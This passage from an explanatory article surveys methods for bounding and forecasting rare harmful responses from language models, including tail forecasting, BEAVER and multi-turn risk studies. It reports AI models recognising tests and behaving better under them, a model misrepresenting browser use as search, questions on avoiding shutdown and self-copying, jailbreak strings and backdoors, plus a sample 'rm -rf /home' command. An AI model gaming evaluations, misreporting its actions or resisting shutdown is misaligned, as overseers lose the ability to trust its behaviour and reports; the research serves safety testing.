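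A trained network breaks this chain. Its developer can write a requirement for the whole network, such as finding the runway in 99.9% of images, but nobody writes requirements for its individual weights. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for US regulators from the committee drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, states that people cannot directly understand the learned design or trace it to what the system is for. With a chatbot, even the requirement for the whole system is vague, because "never give a harmful answer" depends on an oracle to decide which answers are harmful.

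Engineers write tests from the requirements, then check those tests by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code they exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the spoiler rule, that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Code that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

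Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a language model. In the simplest design, the forward pass is the same long series of multiplications and additions whatever the prompt. A request for a pancake recipe can run nearly every line of the code, so testers could reach full coverage without learning how the model answers a question about explosives.

Of the evidence used to certify flight-control software, process records carry over best to language models. A developer can record the exact data, code and settings behind a training run and have someone independent review them. But a training log lets the reviewer confirm only that the training ran as planned, not spot mistakes as they could by reading a programmer's code.

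Experts disagree about whether all this care makes ordinary software reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that regulators required a very low failure rate and then, since nobody could demonstrate it, accepted weaker evidence. Some engineers later used the same argument to defend the standard, saying that nobody should demand an impossible demonstration. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. They suggested that good practice instead supports the claim that a program may contain no faults at all. That claim is plausible for a short program that controls spoilers, but hard to believe of a language model, whose developer already knows that it sometimes gets things wrong. Any argument that a language model is safe therefore has to return to failure rates.

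### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to adapt certification to trained models with an approach it calls learning assurance. Nobody can review a model's weights line by line, so the developer has to justify the data and the training process, then show that the model works on data it has not seen. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

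The work starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and claimed to work. For a camera that finds the runway, the domain might be paved runways, in daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility, from certain heights and angles. The developer then has to show that the data is complete (it covers the whole domain) and representative (conditions appear in about the proportions the system will meet). A set of a million photographs would be incomplete if only three showed wet runways. A set with as many snowy runways as clear ones might be complete, but an error rate measured on it would be misleading for an airport in Spain.

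This is hard even for a camera. Ten conditions with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations, so engineers have to judge which ones matter. Good data does not guarantee a good model, so EASA also asks for evidence that the model generalises and withstands disturbances.

For a general chatbot, the first step fails because no one can list the conditions that make up "anything a person might type". The second step fails too if the developer can't see the training data, or has too much of it to know what it contains. A narrower task is more promising, such as turning coded airport weather reports into plain English. Engineers can describe that domain and could build a complete and representative test set for it. But if the model learned its English from undisclosed text, the case would rest mostly on the test set, and the rule of three would apply again.

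### Whether the new rules admit language models

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without labels. They leave generative AI to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

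In June, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance that goes further, adding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and systems that operate with no person present. The announcement does not mention language models. EASA's conference paper lists them as an emerging technology for discussion, which does not give them a route to approval.

The industry standard, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. According to the committee's 2025 slides, the first edition will cover only supervised learning, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. The slides don't mention language models. Predicting the next word of a text is arguably supervised learning,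 since the text supplies the right answer, but most chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning, which the committee has put off until a second edition.

The first edition also stops at level C, so no one could use it for software whose failure might cause a crash. SAE International and EUROCAE say they set this limit because the technology is new. The limit also makes the required failure rate practical to test. Under European guidance for large aircraft, failures of level C severity should occur less than about once per 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months with 100 copies running.

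In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommended designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. EASA now applies a similar idea to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies everything a tool produces, the tool itself may not need approval. A language model could qualify even if nobody knows its failure rate or training data, as long as the check can catch its mistakes.

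## Forecasting rare harmful answers from a limited test

A zero-failure test counts every clean conversation the same, whether the model had almost no chance of giving a harmful answer or a 1% chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences in probability to predict failures that a test was too small to show. Most of its authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

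### A probability for each prompt

Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. If 3 out of 10,000 responses to a prompt contain harmful instructions, the prompt's elicitation probability is about 0.0003.

Many prompts seem to have small probabilities of this kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get round safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. That figure may be too high, because another model judged the responses and its mistakes add up over so many responses. A judge that wrongly flagged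 one harmless response in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once.

The more prompts a service receives, the more unusual ones it will get, and much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Among 100 prompts, the highest probability will typically be near the cutoff for the top 1% of all prompts. Among 100,000, it will typically be near the cutoff for the top 0.001%, and a test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none that high. Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among n prompts the worst-query risk.

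They also forecast the share of prompts above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one response:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. With 300,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, it is about 95%.

### Extending the tail

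Engineers use extreme-value theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. According to the theory, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, partly by analogy with the regular way a model's errors shrink as training increases. Their choice is supported by how well it fits the data rather than by a proof.

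The forecast takes six steps.

1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the future prompts, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share S of test prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the second, and so on.
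4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
5. For n future prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Turn the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest happen to lie exactly on a line. Four of them are shown.

| Rank in the test | Share S | Elicitation probability p | Score ψ |
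|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1 in 33,000 | −2.34 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 1 in 200,000 | −2.50 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 |

The line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 future prompts, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score for the worst prompt is −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.017. The developer should expect that prompt to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although the worst prompt in the test did so once in 10,000.

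The same result follows from the exponents. Between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of prompts, the probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks in size by a third. A straight line means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, from −4 to −2.67 and then to −1.78. The probability is then 10 to the power −1.78, or about 0.017.

Even if the line is right, about 37% of batches of 100,000 prompts would by chance contain no prompt as bad as the forecast. The forecast is also sensitive to the ten prompts used to fit the line. If the top prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer had been 1 in 30,000, with the others on a line down to the same one in a million, the forecast would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

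### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

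To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, or of a keyword in that sentence. A smaller but more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the responses that contained the keyword. This is a crude way to detect harmful responses, since it would also count a response that mentioned an ingredient only to warn against it.

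Another experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without attackers. The model answered two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). The researchers forecast how likely the model would be to pick the worse answer under whichever system prompt encouraged that answer most.

The table converts their average errors into factors, so "50 times" means that a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

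| Forecast by Jones and colleagues | Tail method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the fixed harmful sentence | 50 times | 240 times |
| Share of prompts that make the keyword likely | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one fixed harmful sentence | 20 times | 330 times |
| Highest probability of a full answer with the keyword | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

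The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores, except in the fourth row, where it reuses the highest value from the test.

An estimate that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful, because the probabilities in that row are tiny and differ enormously between prompts. The tail method's estimates were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The bell curve's estimates were too low 72% of the time. Low estimates are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

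The fourth row is closest to what a developer needs to know. In some of those cases, no test prompt had reached an elicitation probability of 50%, but a later prompt did. The method predicted three quarters of these cases, and a developer relying on it would have missed the rest.

### What the forecast assumes

In the invented example, 1,000 prompts tried once each would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. The rule of three would then support only the claim that fewer than 3 responses in 1,000 are harmful. The tail method extracts more information from the same prompts because it measures how close each one came to producing a harmful answer, and it can warn of a failure before anyone has seen one.

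The forecast requires a stronger assumption than the zero-failure bound. The bound holds however failures are spread among prompts, provided that the test is a random sample of real use. The forecast also requires the pattern in the top ten prompts to continue among prompts a hundred times rarer. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is in a language that the model's safety training missed. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none of these, so the fitted line will not account for them.

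Jones and colleagues also don't give the probability that the forecast is wrong, leaving uncertainty estimates to later work. The forecast is therefore weaker than a confidence bound, although neither requires the training data. Their largest forecast was from 100 prompts to 90,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they did not test a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 prompts to a billion.

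### Measuring very small probabilities

Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of responses to a single prompt. Testing 1,000 prompts this way takes about as many responses as the thirty million clean conversations discussed earlier.

With importance sampling, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.2 and the original gives it with probability 0.0002, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method requires the model's weights, which outsiders often don't have.

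They used these estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen prompts, and the forecasts matched the results well. But the test was easier than real deployment. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split them at random, so versions of the same request would usually appear in both the test set and the unseen set. The unseen set was also only a little over twice the size of the test set.

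*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only ordinary access to a model. In a simplified version, RareTrap keeps the tenth of prompts that produced the worst responses, generates similar prompts, keeps the worst tenth of those, and repeats. Three such stages reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. But the prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

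### New users and deliberate attacks

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, but a developer can't count on future users behaving like past ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed a reply and had a new model write a new one. Automated graders estimated how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, and the team compared these forecasts with real traffic after release.

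For GPT-5.4, the change in conversations alone would have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those using recent ChatGPT conversations. These errors are modest, but the researchers caution that they are weak evidence of what happens when a new model has new abilities, such as using new tools.

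Deliberate attacks are harder to forecast because attackers look for prompts that work. Even an ordinary rewording can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a one in a million chance of answering a request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes. The most effective of 25 rewordings, none of them designed as an attack, raised that chance to 19%.

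Once attackers find such a prompt, they can send it repeatedly and share it. The 1.7% prompt in the invented example would yield a harmful answer after about 60 tries on average, however rarely ordinary users sent it. Wadhwa and colleagues' exact limits could show how dangerous that prompt is, but not which prompt an attacker will find next.

### Models that recognise a test

A forecast also fails if the model behaves better in tests than in use. If evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the model more cautious, the probabilities measured in the test will all be too low, and so will the forecast from the line fitted to them. If the true probabilities in the invented example were ten times higher than the measured ones, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have about an 8% chance of producing a harmful answer, instead of 1.7%.

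In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had increased during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. In tests of whether the model would misbehave, the rate at which its written reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A March 2026 post by OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, adds that this happened before any safety training, and that the model had not been trained on tests of this kind. The researchers also found that such reasoning affected how often the model misbehaved.

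A model may not write down everything it recognises in its reasoning. In one test, o3 reasoned about oversight or grading in 54.9% of samples at an earlier stage of training and in 2.7% at release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well or had just stopped writing down thoughts about oversight and grading.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, directly asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts were tests and which were real. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.76 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models act differently when they spot a test.

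### Testing on real conversations

One way to make tests harder for a model to recognise is to draw the prompts from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports results that support this. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

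That comparison was favourable, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had written itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations written by an older one. Li and colleagues found that models judged Claude's transcripts to be more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini, and the gap remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the latest messages. They compared models from different companies, so the effect may be smaller between two versions of GPT.

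Realistic prompts also don't guarantee an accurate forecast. OpenAI's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but its forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was far too low. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers blame most of the error on differences between the replay system and the live one, which they may be able to fix. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts did not clearly beat assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, though they did better on behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

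Rare failures remain difficult to forecast, because most real conversations are harmless. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still allow 5,000 failures in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance. A tail fit like Jones and colleagues' might also help, but they tested theirs only on prompts written by a model, so we don't know whether real conversations follow the same pattern.

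## BEAVER: bounding all responses to one prompt

A forecast can be wrong. Years before ChatGPT, other researchers tried to prove what a neural network would do on every input in a chosen range, and they succeeded with very small networks.

### Proofs about small networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Engineers had built the networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested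 points.

Each network contains 300 nodes called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the node is "on") or zero otherwise (the node is "off"). If we fix which nodes are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, which a standard technique called the simplex method can search quickly. But 300 nodes can be on or off in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

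Reluplex looks for an input that breaks a given rule. It lets the nodes' values be inconsistent at first and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a node on and one with it off, only when that node keeps needing repair. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the rule. Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the nodes to settle the rest.

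One rule was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the rule covered, in about eight hours. It took about 110 hours to prove a different rule for 41 networks, and ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, and the engineers planned to fix this by retraining.

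The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Even the successful proofs had a small gap, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledged did not guarantee a correct result.

### Why the method does not carry over

Reluplex struggled with some networks of 300 nodes, and language models have billions of weights. A much faster computer wouldn't be enough, because proving a language model safe is a different problem from the one Reluplex solves.

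A collision-avoidance network turns five numbers into one piece of advice in a single forward pass. The rule "if another aircraft is directly ahead, never advise 'clear of conflict'" can be written as a range of those five numbers and a comparison between the network's five output scores. A language model runs a forward pass for every token and makes a random choice after each. Its safety rule is about the finished text, and nobody can write "this code has a security hole" as an inequality between the numbers in the model's last layer.

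It is also more useful to know how likely a harmful response is than whether one is possible, since a sampled model can produce almost any response. BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues released in December 2025 and have since revised, bounds this probability for one prompt at a time.

### A tree of responses

BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. It starts with an empty response and runs the model once to get the probability of every first token. Each token becomes a branch. BEAVER then picks the most probable branch, runs the model again to get the probabilities of the next token, and repeats. When a branch reaches the end of a response, the oracle labels that response as a pass or a fail.

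The tips of the tree at any moment form what Wadhwa and colleagues call the frontier. It contains finished responses that have passed, finished responses that have failed, and everything BEAVER has not yet resolved. The bounds on the probability of a passing response are then

lower bound = total probability of the responses that passed

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses that failed

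Suppose responses with a total probability of 0.60 have passed and responses with a total probability of 0.10 have failed. The other 0.30 is unresolved. The probability of a safe response is then at least 0.60, if all the unresolved responses fail, and at most 0.90, if they all pass.

Wadhwa and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a command that lists all the files in a folder. The oracle rejects any command that contains `rm`, which deletes files, or `chmod`, which changes who may use them. It also rejects any command that refers to the system's password file. The first forward pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15 and `rm` 0.12, with the rest spread over other options. BEAVER follows `ls` first. The table shows each finished response that BEAVER checks.

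| Forward passes so far | Response judged | Probability | Verdict | Bounds on a passing response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.30 | Pass | 0.30 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls` | 0.18 | Pass | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | Pass | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Fail | 0.58 to 0.91 |

BEAVER stops here because the user set its tolerance to 0.08, so it ignores any branch with a probability of 0.08 or less. The many small branches that remain have a total probability of 0.33.

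A command that contains `rm` or `chmod` fails however it continues, so BEAVER can reject each of those branches as soon as it appears. This lowers the upper bound to 0.83 and saves three forward passes. Early rejection works only for oracles where later text cannot undo a failure.

### Why the bounds hold whenever BEAVER stops

The tree starts with a single tip of probability 1. When BEAVER expands a tip, the probabilities of the new branches add up to that tip's probability, so the total stays at 1. Every possible response is therefore either a finished tip or a continuation of exactly one unfinished tip.

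Expanding a tip changes neither bound, because it only splits the tip's probability among several new unresolved tips. Judging a finished response either raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one. The interval between the bounds therefore never widens, and it always contains the true value, so a user can stop at any point and still have a valid result.

In practice BEAVER can't store a branch for every token in the vocabulary, so it keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step and counts the probability of the rest as unresolved. This widens the interval but keeps it valid.

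Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that, among methods that explore the tree one forward pass at a time, taking the most probable branch first needs the fewest passes to resolve everything above a given tolerance. The number of passes is manageable because the probabilities of all partial responses of any one length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above 0.001. At that tolerance, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 passes for responses of up to 32 tokens, although a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁶⁰ different 32-token responses.

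The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exact. On real hardware they vary slightly between runs, and two identical runs gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 prompts out of 300.

### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on three tasks. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters (weights).

- Email addresses. The prompt lists five people with their addresses and asks for a sixth person's. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the archives of Enron, the collapsed energy company.
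- Insecure code. The model continues a C or C++ file that breaks off just before a line known to be insecure, and a set of pattern-matching rules checks what it writes.
- Toxic text. The model continues a sentence chosen to provoke toxic language, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result.

Each request came with a system prompt written to push the model towards failing. Responses had at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks.

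BEAVER classified a prompt as risky if it proved that the chance of a failing response was above 10%, and as safe if it proved that the chance was 10% or less. It left all other prompts undecided. The table totals these verdicts for 300 prompts per task on each of the five models.

| Task | Risky | Safe | Open | Average forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
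| Insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxic text | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

The standard for "safe" is generous here, since a model could meet it on a prompt and still fail one time in ten. Even so, BEAVER certified only about one in seven of the insecure-code and toxicity cases. On toxic text, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was certified safe on 142 of its 300 prompts, while Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B were certified safe on a combined 2 out of 900.

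BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt for code or toxicity and a few seconds for email addresses. By checking 32 prompts at once, it finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model.

Lowering the tolerance settles more of the open prompts but requires many more passes. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the open prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of passes from 219 to 6,126.

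BEAVER's results also depend on the sampling settings. The main results use temperature 1, with no tokens cut off. When the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.7 and restricted the model to its most likely tokens, the number of safe prompts for Qwen3-4B on insecure code rose from 53 to 189, while the number of risky ones barely changed. These settings concentrate the probability on fewer responses, so BEAVER can resolve more of it. A developer would have to check the model under the settings that users will get.

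### Certainty compared with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a simpler program that draws random responses, checks each new one and adds its exact probability to the appropriate total. The simpler program's bounds are also guaranteed to hold, but it has to generate a complete response every time, and repeated responses don't tighten the bounds.

On toxic text, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it did so only 1.2 times as often. On email addresses, their verdicts were almost the same, but sampling needed about 13 times as many passes.

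The 7.6 figure applies only to testers who insist on certainty. A tester who accepts a small chance of error can identify most bad prompts with a handful of samples, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If x out of n independent trials fail, the limits of the 95% interval are two failure rates:

- the lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have a 2.5% chance
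- the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance

If 10 out of 20 responses to a prompt are toxic, the 95% confidence interval for the toxicity rate runs from 27% to 73%, which is enough to call the prompt risky. If none of n responses are toxic, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives a slightly lower upper limit, 3/n, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

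### From one prompt to a population of prompts

The same interval can extend BEAVER's results beyond the prompts it checked. Wadhwa and colleagues drew each set of 300 prompts at random from a population of 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of requests and hostile system prompts. On email addresses, BEAVER found 153 of the 300 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B. With 95% confidence, it would find between 45% and 57% of the whole population risky.

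For every model, at least 42% of the email population was risky. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the detailed results support it only for email addresses. Across models, the lower limits ranged from 27% to 46% for insecure code and from 14% to 90% for toxic text.

These percentages come from prompts that the researchers designed to cause failures, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. The email oracle also doesn't check how the model arrived at an address, so a correct guess from a company's naming pattern counts as a leak.

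The method could in principle also support a reassuring claim. But even if all 300 prompts had been found safe, up to 1.2% of the population of prompts might be unsafe, and the model could still fail up to one time in ten on the rest.

Any such claim depends on a precise description of the population and on independent draws from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for describing populations and sampling from them. The user stores questions or facts in a graph, a set of points with links between related ones. A short program picks points at random, turns them into a prompt, sends it to the model and passes the response to a judge. Lumos repeats this as many times as the user asks and calculates the interval.

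Lumos also has rules that keep the statistics valid, such as requiring a language model acting as judge to start a fresh session for every response, because remembering earlier cases would make the trials depend on each other. Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with an earlier version of BEAVER and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under their hostile prompts. In another test, a model that interprets images gave wrong and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

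### Conversations

A user who gets a refusal can ask again, so a bound on one response may not cover a whole conversation. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, applied the statistical approach to whole conversations. They prepared 100 related questions for each of 68 dangerous goals involving chemical or biological weapons or cybercrime. They then linked questions with similar meanings and generated each conversation by following a random route along the links. In one version, the next question also depended on whether the model had refused the last one.

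For each goal and each way of choosing questions, the researchers ran 50 conversations and asked GPT-4o whether any response had revealed the dangerous information. They then calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of harmful conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the chemical and biological goals, with a typical interval of 0.1% to 10.6%, the result of one harmful conversation in 50. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with an interval of 72% to 94% in one set of cybercrime conversations.

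The high figure is clear evidence of danger, but the low one is weak evidence of safety because 50 conversations can't rule out a failure rate of 10%. Wang and colleagues needed only ordinary access to each model, so their method works on commercial systems that BEAVER can't analyze.

Multiplying single-turn guarantees gives a weak guarantee for a long conversation. If a model is guaranteed at least a 99% chance of staying safe on each turn, the guarantee for 50 turns is only about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by sorting conversation states into groups, then bounding the chance of staying safe within a group and of moving safely to another.

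Whichever method a tester uses, a claim about conversations also needs an assumption about the user. Angell and colleagues make this point about their own estimates of rare failures, which cover single questions. Extending those estimates to conversations would require a model of how a user reacts to each reply.

### Bounds that can show danger but not safety

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) describes another way to search the tree of responses. The method compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless example responses, then explores the branches that most resemble the harmful ones. Whenever the oracle flags a branch, the method adds that branch's probability to a running total.

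The true probability of harm must be at least that total, even if the comparison of internal activity is a poor guide, because a poor guide only makes the search find less. The total doesn't count harm in branches the search never reached, so it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

In one experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful responses, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful response was zero to 26%. With the same budget, the guided search proved that this probability was at least 2 in 100 trillion. A bound that small is hardly evidence of danger. With a small Llama model, the search reached a more informative lower bound of about one in a million.

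Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models. For Gemma-3-12B, it certified 20 toxicity prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47. It also certified fewer than BEAVER in the other three comparisons. But failures are common on these prompts, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find rare failures.

### What the guarantee leaves out

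BEAVER's bounds cover every response to a prompt, but only up to the length limit. The oracle evaluates a response cut off at 32 tokens as if it were complete, so the bounds don't account for harm that starts after that point.

Raising the limit takes a lot of computation because long responses are individually improbable. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step. The most likely 32-token response then has a probability of about 0.03, but by 66 tokens even the most likely response has a probability below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would never finish a typical paragraph, and the lower bound would stay near zero.

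Models that write out their reasoning before they answer make the problem worse. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning per prompt and bounded only the short answer that followed each one. The bounds are certain for each answer given its chain of reasoning, but the overall guarantee is statistical because the chains are sampled.

The verdicts also depend on an oracle that can be wrong. In an earlier experiment, raising Detoxify's toxicity threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. Both results can be correctly proved because each threshold defines toxicity slightly differently.

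BEAVER needs the probability of each next token, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal in full. Those companies' engineers could run BEAVER, and so could anyone who has downloaded an open model. Like any theorem about a finished model, the bounds can be proved without the training data.

Hidden training data can still matter because the tester may not know which prompts to check. BEAVER can expose a backdoor only if the tester happens to include its trigger in a prompt, the resulting behaviour appears within the length limit, and the oracle recognises it. Ruling out a backdoor would require a bound that holds for every prompt.

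## VALID: a bound that holds for every prompt

A health service that gives patients a chatbot doesn't want it to help them commit tax fraud. The chatbot may refuse a plain request but comply when the user adds a string of odd characters. Attackers find these strings with automated searches and share them, so the health service can't list them all in advance. It needs a guarantee that holds whatever the user types.

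*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method that runs alongside a language model and discards responses that stray from a permitted subject. For a given response, VALID guarantees a bound on its probability that holds for every possible prompt. BEAVER instead bounds the probability of failure over all responses to one prompt.

### What domain certification promises

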